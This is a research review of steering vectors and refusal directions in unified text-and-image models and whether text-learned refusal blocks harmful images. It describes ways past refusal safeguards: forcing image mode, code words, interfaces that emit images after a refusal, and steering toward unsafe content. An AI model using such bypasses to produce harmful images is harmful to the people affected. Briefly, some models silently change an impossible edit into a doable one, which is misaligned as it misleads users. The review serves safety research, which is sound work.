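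The concept rate changes with α, so the researchers summarised each vector by the area under its curve (AUC), scaled to run from 0 to 1. A vector with an AUC of 1 produced a change that the judge identified in every output at every strength. Recovery then compares a vector from the other modality with a native one:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_{\mathrm{img}} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text vector on images})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image vector on images})}$$

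If the image vector has an AUC of 0.80 on images and the text vector has an AUC of 0.60, recovery for images is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Recovery for text is the image vector's AUC on text divided by the text vector's.

Steering can achieve high recovery without removing an attribute, because the judge only compares two outputs. A face that is clearly less sad counts as a full success even if it still looks sad. Likewise, a picture with clearly less blood would count as a success, though a concept detector would still flag it. The judge's agreement with the majority of three human reviewers was only moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

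Recovery also compares each type of vector within its own range of strengths (α), rather than at equal strength. The researchers ended each range just past the point where outputs began to break down. On images, the range for text vectors was 1.5 times as wide as the range for image vectors in UniAR, and three times as wide or slightly more in the other two models.

### Results for the three models

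At UniAR's middle layers, steering vectors found in text had 84% of the effect on generated images that vectors found in images had. In the other direction, vectors found in images had 74% of the effect of text vectors on generated text. The 84% figure rises to 95% when left–right position, a concept that hardly transferred, is excluded.

Text vectors had average recoveries of 1.10 in Emu3.5 and 1.20 in Liquid, so they often steered images better than image vectors did. But the image vectors in those models were weak, with middle-layer AUCs of only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A text vector with an AUC of 0.54 would therefore have a recovery of 1.23 in Emu3.5 but only 0.65 in UniAR, although its effect would be the same.

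Some of the image vectors were also unreliable. When the researchers computed each vector separately from two random halves of its pairs, the two versions usually had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. For the emotion and left–right position image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid, the similarity was between 0.45 and 0.84. The averages also leave out cases where the native vector's AUC was below 0.2, because dividing by such a small number is not meaningful. This removes left–right position from the image averages for Emu3.5 and Liquid but not from UniAR's 84%, which makes UniAR look worse by comparison.

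By another measure, steering appears to have changed the pictures from Emu3.5 and Liquid only slightly. The researchers made two edited versions of each unsteered picture, one toward each pole, then used the image-similarity model DreamSim to place the steered picture on a scale from 0 (like one version) to 100 (like the other). Steering moved UniAR's pictures the most, and those from Emu3.5 and Liquid by only a few points. DreamSim compares whole pictures, so it may understate a change confined to someone's face, but these small shifts are still a reason not to read the recoveries above 1 as strong control.

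UniAR's result may be better than a typical unified model would achieve. Zeng and colleagues chose UniAR partly because steering worked on it, though they also had other good reasons, including its image quality. They describe trying Janus, UniToken and BAGEL first. Their early tests on UniAR gave encouraging results even for concepts that had failed on previous models, such as near and far.

Steering could add the concept to images while leaving them mostly coherent. Averaged over the three models, at 60% of the maximum strength, the concept rate had reached more than 90% of its peak and image coherence was about 90% of its unsteered level. Text degraded more, with fluency down to about three-quarters of its unsteered level by the strength at which the concept rate peaked.

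Steering the image tokens alone was enough, but when Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested Conditioned Activation Transport on two image generators that are not unified models, steering only the image part did not help.

### Which attributes transferred

The table gives recovery for each concept. The first two numeric columns are averages over the three models and three layer ranges. The last two are for UniAR's middle layers, and the final one shows how closely the text and image vectors align.

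| Concept | Text vector on images, all models | Image vector on text, all models | Text vector on images, UniAR | Cosine similarity of the two vectors, UniAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad or happy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
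| Far or near | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Vectors found in text steered images well for every concept except left–right position. Vectors found in images steered text less consistently, especially for size. This inconsistency matters less for preventing harmful images, because a developer would want to compute the vector from text. Matched pairs are easier to write in text, and using text avoids having to make harmful pictures.

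The recovery of 0.08 for left–right position comes from UniAR alone, because the image vectors for this concept were too weak in the other two models. The text vectors barely controlled position in writing either, so they may just be poor vectors. The method may also suit this concept badly, because it adds the same vector to every image token, whereas moving a cup to the right means removing it from one part of the picture and adding it to another. That can't be the whole explanation for the low recovery, because UniAR's image vector did move objects to some extent.

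The failure also doesn't prove that models keep their spatial knowledge of text and images separate. *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (Kang, 2026) reports that skills in spatial relations can transfer between understanding images and generating them. A single fixed vector may be too simple to represent spatial relations. This could make it harder to steer models away from images whose harm depends on how the scene is arranged, such as who is pointing a gun at whom.

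### How formal language becomes formal clothing

Zeng and colleagues also tried attributes that belong mainly to language or mainly to vision. They inspected these results in UniAR by eye, so the results are examples rather than measurements.

One vector came from pairs of formal and colloquial sentences, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". When the researchers added it to image tokens, a person at a desk gained a suit and documents, a pair of shoes became dress shoes, and a basket of laundry became a neat stack. None of the prompts mentioned clothing style or formality. Steering toward colloquial language made the scenes warmer and more cluttered.

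A steering vector made from English sentences and their French translations gave houses mansard roofs and changed the writing on posters to made-up, French-looking words. It also made people look more feminine, though nothing in the translations suggested that change. An English–Chinese vector mostly added lettering to the images.

Vectors for some visual attributes also affected text. A vector for low image resolution made the model's descriptions shorter and vaguer. One steered answer, about the view from a window, had 36 words and included "I'm not sure what I'm doing", while other vectors of the same strength gave answers of 57 to 73 words. A vector for camera height worked well on images but barely changed freely written text.

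A developer who steers images with a text vector would therefore need to check the images for side effects that don't appear in the text, such as a change in people's apparent gender. The French vector also changed only what the prompt left open, so scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every strength. If safety vectors behave the same way, they would be weakest against prompts that describe the harmful content explicitly. Negative prompting also works poorly on such prompts.

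### Why the vectors can match when the hidden states do not

A direction found in text works on images even though the hidden states for text and images lie far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. For the other concepts, the ratio ranges from 7 to 40. Emu3.5 and Liquid show the same separation.

A steering vector is the difference between the hidden states of two images or two sentences, so whatever all images or all sentences share cancels out. Suppose a happy sentence has the hidden state (1, 0) and a sad one (−1, 0), while a happy image has (1, 21.9) and a sad one (0, 20). The happy image is about 2 units from the sad image and 22 from the happy sentence. But subtracting sad from happy gives a text vector of (2, 0) and an image vector of (1, 1.9), and their cosine similarity is 0.47, the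 same as for emotion in UniAR.

A similarity of 0.47 is high for vectors with 4,096 coordinates, because two random vectors with that many coordinates almost always have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Five of the eight concepts in UniAR had similarities between 0.14 and 0.60.

The gap between text and images is also why MARS needed its correction for images. Adding a vector needs no such correction, because it shifts an image token from its current position.

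But vectors can transfer from text to images without pointing the same way. UniAR's text and image vectors for size are nearly perpendicular, but the text vector still recovered 73% of the effect on images. In Liquid's middle layers, the two emotion vectors have a similarity of only 0.02, and recovery was 103%. This may be because several directions can affect the same attribute. For example, if the size of a drawn object depended on the sum of two coordinates, adding either of the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would enlarge it. Wollschläger and colleagues similarly found that several independent directions can control refusal.

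The similarity of the vectors does not reliably predict whether steering will transfer. In UniAR, similarity correlated with recovery on images at 0.76 across 21 combinations of concept and layer range. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the correlations were −0.27 and −0.12, neither clearly different from zero. A developer would therefore have to test for transfer by adding the vector and checking the generated images.

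### Studies that compare hidden states

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found that some unified models represent text and images almost completely separately. The researchers compared the hidden states of 10,000 pictures and their captions. In Chameleon, which learned text and images together from the start, the typical cosine similarity stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it started at 0.2 and fell to zero by the last layers. When they clustered the hidden states, no cluster in either model contained both text and images. Janus and VILA-U, which started from language models, mixed the two in their late layers.

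These results are compatible with successful steering, because Zeng and colleagues found the same separation in models where vectors transferred. The size of the separation depends on how researchers measure it. In UniAR, the raw cosine similarity is 0.65 between a random text token and a random image token, and 0.75 between two random text tokens. Both values are high because all the hidden states share a large common component. After the researchers rescaled the hidden states and removed that component, the similarity between text and image tokens fell to −0.17.

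*The Narrow Gate* also shows that images can strongly influence text despite the two being separate. In Chameleon, most of the information about an input image reaches the text through a single token placed just after the image. When Serra and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to that token, Chameleon's caption score on one dataset fell from 0.34 to 0.04. When they replaced the token's hidden state with one from a picture of a different animal, the model's output favoured the new animal over the original in about 90% of cases. They studied only how images affect text, not how text affects the images a model generates.

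Yang, Kong and Rao (2026), in *Pseudo-Unification*, compared ten unified models by how widely their hidden vectors spread out, which they call entropy. BAGEL's entropy was between 5.8 and 6.5 for text prompts and between 9.6 and 10.1 for images. In Harmon, a much smaller model, the two ranges overlapped. In one of the paper's examples, BAGEL worked out in words that the answer to a question was the American flag but failed to draw it, while Harmon included the flag in both its text and its image.

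The American flag example shows that a model can express a fact in text without applying it in an image. The entropy figures are weaker evidence about steering, because two sets of vectors can have very different spreads and still share a direction, and the study did not add vectors to any of the models.

### Why an edited fact can fail to reach the picture

The UniKE benchmark, by Gao and colleagues, gives a less encouraging result than the steering experiments. The benchmark's factual edits, such as making apples blue, succeeded far more often in text than in images.

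Part of this gap comes from how UniKE measures success in text. An edit counts as successful if the model's most likely next token matches the first token of the new answer. When the test placed the same object in a realistic scene, success in text fell by about 70%. When asked to write out the relevant knowledge, the edited models wrote the new fact in only 44% to 62% of cases. Many edits had therefore changed the model's response to a particular sentence more than its general knowledge.

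Even when the model could state the new fact, its pictures often didn't show it. With one editing method, BLIP3-o wrote the new fact in 61.7% of cases, but only 17.3% of its pictures showed it, even though the image generator had received the written explanation. Some facts, such as who created something, are hard to show in a picture, and a model trained on many pictures of red apples may still draw them red after the edit.

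Gao and colleagues also measured how much an edit changed the signal the image generator received, using 1 minus the cosine similarity, where 0 means no change in direction. The edit alone changed the signal by 0.018 to 0.031, depending on the model. When the model first wrote out the fact, the change was 0.064 to 0.154.

Steering avoids this bottleneck. Gao and colleagues changed the weights of a language model, which could affect the image only through the output passed to a separate diffusion network. Zeng and colleagues added the vector directly to the image tokens and could increase its strength until the image broke down. Their target was also easier, because a vector for blue can make any image bluer, while an edit to the color of apples has to change apples without changing tomatoes.

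The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but both their models and their methods differ, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more. Gao and colleagues tested no model in which text and images form one stream. Editing facts in UniAR or Liquid would show whether sharing all the weights helps an edit change the generated image.

Other research suggests the problem is not specific to UniKE. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) also reports that new knowledge on the understanding side does not easily carry over to generated images, and that it helps if the model reasons in writing first. *Modal Aphasia* reports a gap in the other direction, where leading models can reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly but get crucial details wrong when they describe it in words.

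Shared weights may not be enough for steering vectors found in text to work on images. Qiu and colleagues, who taught models the names of new objects, argue that reading and drawing must also use a common semantic format where information enters the shared network. They compared four models and found the relevant effect only in those that read images through a semantic encoder. This fits UniAR's strong results, since its image tokens are semantic. But UniAR differs from Emu3.5 and Liquid in other ways, so the type of token is only a likely explanation.

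### Steering between the two halves of BAGEL

Wang and Li (2026), in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*, tested steering mainly on BAGEL, which has separate weights for text and image generation. According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li found that text vectors transferred well to image generation, but image vectors had little effect on text. Transfer to text was also limited in the autoregressive models they tested.

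The two studies agree about using text vectors to steer images, which matters most for preventing harmful images, but disagree about whether image vectors can steer text. Zeng and colleagues point to differences in method that could explain the disagreement. Wang and Li computed both kinds of vector from short text inputs, whereas Zeng and colleagues computed image vectors from pictures. Wang and Li also tested short answers to questions, while Zeng and colleagues let the models write freely, which gives an attribute such as mood more chances to appear.

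It is less obvious why text vectors should work in BAGEL. Its image weights began as a copy of its text weights, and the two sets still share attention, so some directions may have kept the same meaning in both. If so, a developer may not need a fully shared model to steer images with text vectors. But training could reduce this compatibility more in some models than in others.

These vectors would probably be more useful for preventing some kinds of harm than others. Nudity and gore are fairly general visual attributes, like dirtiness or chaos, so they are plausible targets for a text vector. Preventing a model from drawing a particular politician or logo is more like editing a fact, because the change must apply to one subject and leave similar ones alone. A fraudulent document or a threatening arrangement of harmless objects may have no single feature to target, which is also a problem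 for erasure.

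## Whether refusal learned from text stops harmful images

Refusal learned from text can stop a harmful image when the model can output either text or an image, but the little evidence available suggests that it doesn't when the software forces the model to output an image. No one appears to have published the most direct test, which would add a refusal direction computed from text to a unified model's image tokens and count the resulting harmful images.

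### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting refusal to carry over to images goes like this:

1. In a language model, adding one vector to the hidden states makes the model refuse.
2. A unified model generates images with the same weights as text.
3. Vectors computed from text change the picture when added to image tokens.
4. Adding the refusal direction to image tokens should therefore suppress harmful images.

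Zeng and colleagues write that a steering intervention that makes a model safer, for which they cite the work on refusal directions, "should automatically transfer to visual capabilities". Their experiments covered only harmless attributes such as age and colour.

The claim about refusal vectors is well supported for chat models, but a unified model may have little refusal left to strengthen. D'Incà and colleagues list this as a limitation of MARS, which assumes the underlying language model has a refusal direction. BAGEL may not have one. *FlexUMM* (2026), a paper on varying how many layers a unified model uses, reports that BAGEL rejected only 5.07% of requests on Uni-SafeBench.

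A researcher could still compute a direction for BAGEL, because harmful and harmless requests differ whether or not the model refuses any of them. But that direction might represent the harmful subject matter and have little connection to refusal.

One-stream models such as Liquid generate text and images with the same weights, while Janus-Pro and BAGEL use partly separate weights. Gao and colleagues found that factual edits transfer weakly, which is a further reason for caution, although they didn't test any one-stream models.

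There is good evidence that text vectors can steer image tokens, but it concerns vectors for what an output contains or looks like. A vector for "happy" has an obvious counterpart in a picture, but the refusal direction controls how a model responds to a request, and it isn't obvious what would correspond to this in a picture. So even if the earlier premises are true, it doesn't follow that refusal learned from text stops harmful images.

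### Refusing is something a model does in words

The refusal direction works largely by making the opening words of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", more likely. At an image position, the model can only choose among image patches, none of which expresses a refusal.

The effect is easiest to see at the last layer. Leaving out the normalisation that models apply there, adding αr to the hidden state changes the score of each token v as follows:

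$$z'_v = z_v + \alpha\, w_v \cdot r$$

Here r is the refusal direction and w_v is the row of the output layer that produces the score for token v. If the vector raises the scores of all image tokens by the same amount, their probabilities relative to each other don't change.

Suppose a one-stream model is choosing its next token from four candidates: the word "I'm" and patches of skin, cloth and background. The vector adds 4 to the score of "I'm" and 0.5 to the score of each patch.

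| Candidate | Score before steering | Score after steering | Probability before, any token allowed | Probability after, any token allowed | Probability before and after, only image tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm" | 1 | 5 | 20% | 89% | – |
| Skin | 2 | 2.5 | 53% | 7% | 67% |
| Cloth | 1 | 1.5 | 20% | 3% | 24% |
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 7% | 1% | 9% |

Steering makes a refusal very likely when the model may choose any token, but the same vector has no effect when the software allows only image tokens. Janus-Pro's separate output layer imposes this restriction automatically because it has no entries for words. BAGEL generates an image by outputting a velocity for the whole picture at every step rather than choosing tokens, so it can't switch to a refusal halfway through.

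In a real model, the vector would probably raise some patches more than others, and researchers usually add it at a middle layer, where later layers can transform it, so it would probably change the picture somehow. The example shows only that a vector can be very good at causing refusals without making any picture safer.

Training on written refusals doesn't teach Liquid to refuse with an image, such as a blank square or a picture of a written apology. Drawing either one would take about a thousand consistent tokens. The first token of an image also constrains what follows much less than the first word of an answer does. For example, a patch of grey wall in the top left corner fits a harmful picture as well as a harmless one.

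### The vector could push images the wrong way

No experiment has shown how a refusal direction affects a forced image, so its possible effects have to be inferred from how researchers compute it. It could, for example, make the image more harmful.

Adding the refusal direction moves the model toward the state it is in when it reads a harmful request. This is useful in a chat model because that state leads to a refusal. In forced image mode, the model might instead draw what harmful requests tend to be about.

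Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for how violent the subject is and one for how likely the model is to refuse. Harmful requests average (3, 4) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Adding this vector while the model answers a question about a beach produces a refusal, and the violence coordinate hardly matters because the answer ends with the refusal. If the model has to draw the beach, the refusal coordinate has no way to affect the output, but the violence coordinate may still affect the picture.

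If a researcher removed the violent part and kept only (0, 4), the remaining vector in this example would cause refusals in text but have no effect on images. Subtracting the violent part from the image tokens would be more likely to help, but that is ordinary steering away from unwanted content and doesn't use refusal.

The severity of this problem depends on how similar the refusal direction is to the harmfulness direction. Language models represent harmfulness and refusal somewhat separately, but the two directions nearly coincide in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues found that text vectors also steered images best in the middle layers.

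Refusal learned from text might help stop harmful images. Steering with a vector for formal language put people in suits, so an attribute of language can have a visual counterpart that no one built in. If a model's training data often placed refusals or content warnings next to blank or censored pictures, steering along its refusal direction might push its images toward being blank or censored. This is speculation, and it would apply mainly to models trained on documents that mix text and pictures.

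A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would first confirm that the vector makes the unified model refuse in text, then force image mode and add the vector to the image tokens at positive and negative strengths. They would need to compare it with a random vector, because adding any large enough vector can ruin a picture and lower the count of harmful images. They would also need to compare it with a vector computed from safe and unsafe scene descriptions, to find out whether refusal has any effect beyond that of content.

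### When the model chooses whether to draw

The objection about words mostly doesn't apply when the model itself decides whether to start an image. In a one-stream model, the marker that opens an image competes with the first word of a refusal, as the patches competed with "I'm" when any token was allowed, so an image becomes less likely as a refusal becomes more likely.

A refusal direction should therefore work here if it works in the same model's text, although this too is an inference. As in text, it would need a gate to avoid over-refusal. If the model was trained to answer every image request with a picture, it might also give the image marker such a high probability that only very strong steering could change the output.

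The surrounding software also has to withhold the image when the model refuses. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, found that the interfaces of some unified models always produce an image, even after the model declines in writing. With such an interface, a refusal direction could make the model refuse every harmful request in text, and the user could still receive the harmful image.

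### The nearest test so far

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety vector from a text-only language model to make image generators safer. This experiment is the closest to the missing test, but it does not use a refusal direction or a unified model.

They computed the vector from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in the dataset that Chrabąszcz and colleagues built for Conditioned Activation Transport. One pair contrasts a man lying still on a city sidewalk at night with a bloodied corpse in the same place. The vector is the average hidden state for the safe prompts minus the average for the unsafe ones, taken at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen3.5-9B.

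A vector from Llama can't be added directly to an image generator because the two models' hidden states have different sizes and arrangements. Poppi and colleagues ran 27,000 harmless texts through Llama and through the generator's text encoder, the part that processes the prompt, and fitted a mapping between the two sets of hidden states. They used this mapping to convert the safety vector for the text encoder, then added it to every token of the prompt.

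The table shows results on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, using the vector from Llama and a mapping based on singular value decomposition. An image counted as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. FID was computed on images generated from harmless captions.

| Image generator | ASR, no steering (%) | ASR, random vector (%) | ASR, vector from Llama (%) | FID, no steering | FID, vector from Llama |
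|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 | 28.1 | 3.8 | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 | 29.9 | 3.5 | 34.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 22.2 | 8.7 | 31.5 | 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 17.1 | 0.2 | 31.7 | 73.5 |

On Flux1-Schnell, the vector removed most unsafe images with a modest loss of quality, while a random vector had little effect. On Z-Image-Turbo, some of the reduction must come from damage to the pictures, because FID more than doubled and even a random vector removed over 40% of the unsafe images.

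A gentler mapping, fitted by ridge regression, gives a fairer comparison for that model. With this mapping, the safety vector reduced the ASR to 10.5% with an FID of 42.2, compared with 17.1% and 45.8 for the random vector. The direction of the vector therefore matters, and a safety vector found in a text-only model can make another model's images safer.

This supports part of the argument for transfer, but the vector differs from a refusal direction in two ways. It comes from descriptions of scenes, not from requests that a model refuses or accepts, so it represents content. It also points from unsafe to safe, whereas a refusal direction points from harmless to harmful. On a video generator, Poppi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 75% when they moved toward the unsafe descriptions (strength −3) and about 7% when they moved toward the safe ones (strength 5). If a refusal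 direction contains much of the same content, adding it to a forced image could make the image more harmful.

Steering the prompt also avoids the problem that image tokens can't express a refusal, because the generator draws a safer picture from the altered prompt. A developer could do the same in a unified model by steering the prompt tokens, which influence the image tokens through attention. No one appears to have tested this with either kind of vector in a unified model forced to draw harmful content.

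Results from the unmodified Qwen-Image also suggest that an image network can use the hidden states of a model that refuses harmful requests without acquiring its refusals. Qwen-Image processes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, whose 7-billion-parameter version refused most harmful written questions in Li and colleagues' tests. Qwen-Image still produced unsafe images for 38.4% of the I2P prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because few I2P prompts are explicitly harmful and Qwen2.5-VL might have accepted many of them as written requests.

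The mapping technique might also help with unified models that rarely refuse. BAGEL started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does refuse, so a researcher could compute the refusal direction in Qwen and map it to BAGEL. It is unknown whether BAGEL would still respond to it.

### Training Janus-Pro to refuse in text

*Modal Aphasia* tests whether a unified model trained to refuse certain image requests in text can still generate the requested images. The experiment doesn't compute or add a refusal direction.

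The researchers used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content, and trained Janus-Pro in two stages:

1. They taught the model to draw feet when a prompt mentioned "secondary balance units", an expression with fewer than ten results on Google. This imitates the code words that people use in forums to discuss illegal material.
2. They trained it on 110 requests for pictures of feet, some with deliberate misspellings, and 110 harmless requests. For feet, the correct response was a sentence of refusal followed by a token that ends the answer. For everything else, it was "Sure, here's an image of", the content of the prompt and the marker that starts an image.

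Both stages changed only the language backbone. The researchers then let the model choose how to respond, and every response was either the trained refusal or the start of an image. The model refused 89% of requests that named feet but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. It never refused the harmless requests.

The averages come from three training runs that differed a lot. Two of the three models never refused the rare expression, so an average of 24% means the third refused it about 72% of the time. In every run, though, the model refused the rare expression much less often than the plain word. The test also used only two wordings of each kind, one for a single foot and one for a pair, sampled 512 times each. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how this model would treat other phrases.

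The gap reflects a problem with recognising requests more than with refusing to draw. The model had learned the rare expression only as a cue for pictures, so its text side may not have linked the words to their meaning. Other experiments in the paper support this explanation. After the researchers trained Janus-Pro and another unified model, Harmon, on 600 portraits of invented people, both could draw the right face from a name but did little better than guessing when asked about the same person's hair or eye colour. A text-only model might also miss a code word it had learned in another context.

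A gated refusal direction such as MARS steers the model only when the request already activates the direction. A code word that the model doesn't connect with anything harmful probably wouldn't activate it. Steering would then fail on the same requests as refusal training.

In forced image mode, where the researchers inserted the image marker themselves, the models still drew recognisable feet, and refusal training had not reduced their ability to do so. They did this even for prompts that named feet, which they usually refused when they had a choice. Refusal training had taught the models when to start a picture but had not changed what they drew.

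This result is unsurprising given how the model was trained. In the second stage, the examples ended at the image marker, so the model got no training signal about the picture. The researchers also left out the system prompt that had accompanied every refusal during training, so part of the context in which the model had learned to refuse was missing. More thorough safety training might affect images more. Feet are an arbitrary target, and Janus-Pro had no earlier safety training, so the experiment can't show how a broad, long-established tendency to refuse would affect images.

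Harmon can't learn to refuse this way because its image-generation mechanism always outputs an image. With a model like this, a developer would have to change the image, block it, or add a separate text step before image generation.

### Drawing something that the model should know is impossible

Models should also decline impossible edits, such as drying out "the third pond from the left" in a picture with one pond. Shi and colleagues tested how unified models respond to such requests. Their benchmark, Draw-or-Decline, pairs 1,050 of them with similar requests that a model can fulfil. The two mazes in each maze pair, for example, differ by a single cell, which blocks the only path in the impossible version.

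None of the eight models declined more than 1.7% of the impossible requests, even though a refusal in words counted as declining when the model still produced an image. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, correctly completed 51.3% of the solvable mazes and refused none of the unsolvable ones.

The researchers also read the written reasoning of five models. In rare cases, a model noticed the problem and drew anyway, for instance acknowledging a wall in the maze and then drawing a path through it. In at least 96.8% of each model's responses, the model never mentioned in its reasoning that the edit was impossible. It either described objects that weren't there or changed the task into one it could do without saying so. Most of these failures therefore happened before refusal could have any effect.

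Telling the models they were allowed to refuse helped some much more than others. The table shows how often each of the five models completed possible edits and refused impossible ones, with and without this reminder.

| Model | Edits completed, no reminder (%) | Impossible requests refused, no reminder (%) | Edits completed, with reminder (%) | Impossible requests refused, with reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
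| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4 | 0.4 | 68.3 | 5.2 |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 64.0 | 0.5 | 63.9 | 16.9 |
| UniReason | 52.8 | 0.1 | 51.9 | 7.0 |
| Uni-CoT | 42.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| BAGEL | 36.8 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 55.0 |

Prompting raised BAGEL's refusal rate on the impossible requests from zero to 55.0%, so the model could recognise many of them but didn't do so unprompted. UniREdit-BAGEL, a version trained further on editing, reached only 5.2%. The extra training may have strengthened its tendency to always produce a picture, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

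These requests are impossible rather than harmful, and a model might recognise harm more easily than impossibility. It has to compare the instruction with the picture to find out that a pond is missing, whereas the wording of a request for a bomb diagram is enough to show that it is harmful. In both cases, a model that recognises the problem still has to choose between writing a refusal and starting an image.

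### Training that covers both outputs

Shi and colleagues also showed that training can teach a unified model to decline image requests reliably. Their method, VisTA, trains the model on pairs of possible and impossible edits. The model learns to explain in writing whether it can complete the edit, and then starts the image or stops. The trained model, VisTA-BAGEL, refused 93.0% of the impossible requests without a reminder and wrongly refused only 0.8% of the possible ones. It also completed 74.3% of the possible edits, more than any of the eight original models, and never produced an image after refusing.

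The pairs probably explain much of the low rate of wrongful refusals. The two requests in a pair look so similar that the model can't succeed by refusing anything that contains a suspicious word. Developers could also use paired requests to train models to refuse harmful ones, perhaps with the matched safe and unsafe prompts that Poppi and colleagues used. No one appears to have reported results from training on harmful requests this way.

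VisTA teaches the model to decide whether to refuse before it draws, so it works only when the model gets to make that decision. A user who forces the model into image mode, as *Modal Aphasia* did with Janus-Pro, would skip that step. For open models, a developer would also need to train image generation itself, so that a harmful prompt leads to a safer picture when the model can't refuse. Concept erasure does this for single subjects. ChatGPT Images 2.0's thinking mode does it more generally, but OpenAI hasn't published the training method.

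The name of *Ziruibest/SafeUMM*, a checkpoint on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggests that it is a unified model with safety training. Its page presents it as a version of BAGEL, but the description and benchmark scores are those of the original BAGEL. The page lists no safety method, training data or safety results, so there is no evidence that the checkpoint is safer than the original.

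Other improvements to unified models don't seem to make them much safer as a side effect. With *FlexUMM*'s layer-skipping method, BAGEL's refusal rate on Uni-SafeBench rose from 5.07% to 5.23%, and the share of outputs judged unsafe in context fell from 43.72% to 42.35%. The paper suggests that flexible computation helps the model process signs of danger, but changes this small are weak evidence. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* concludes that balancing safety and usefulness well currently requires either separate guardrails or a larger scale than open unified models have.

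A model trained to refuse harmful requests in both text and images would need a separate test for each. A developer could measure refusals when the model can respond with either text or an image, then repeat the same requests with the marker that starts an image inserted and count the harmful pictures. Both tests should include code words and uploaded images, because a model can draw things that it can't name.
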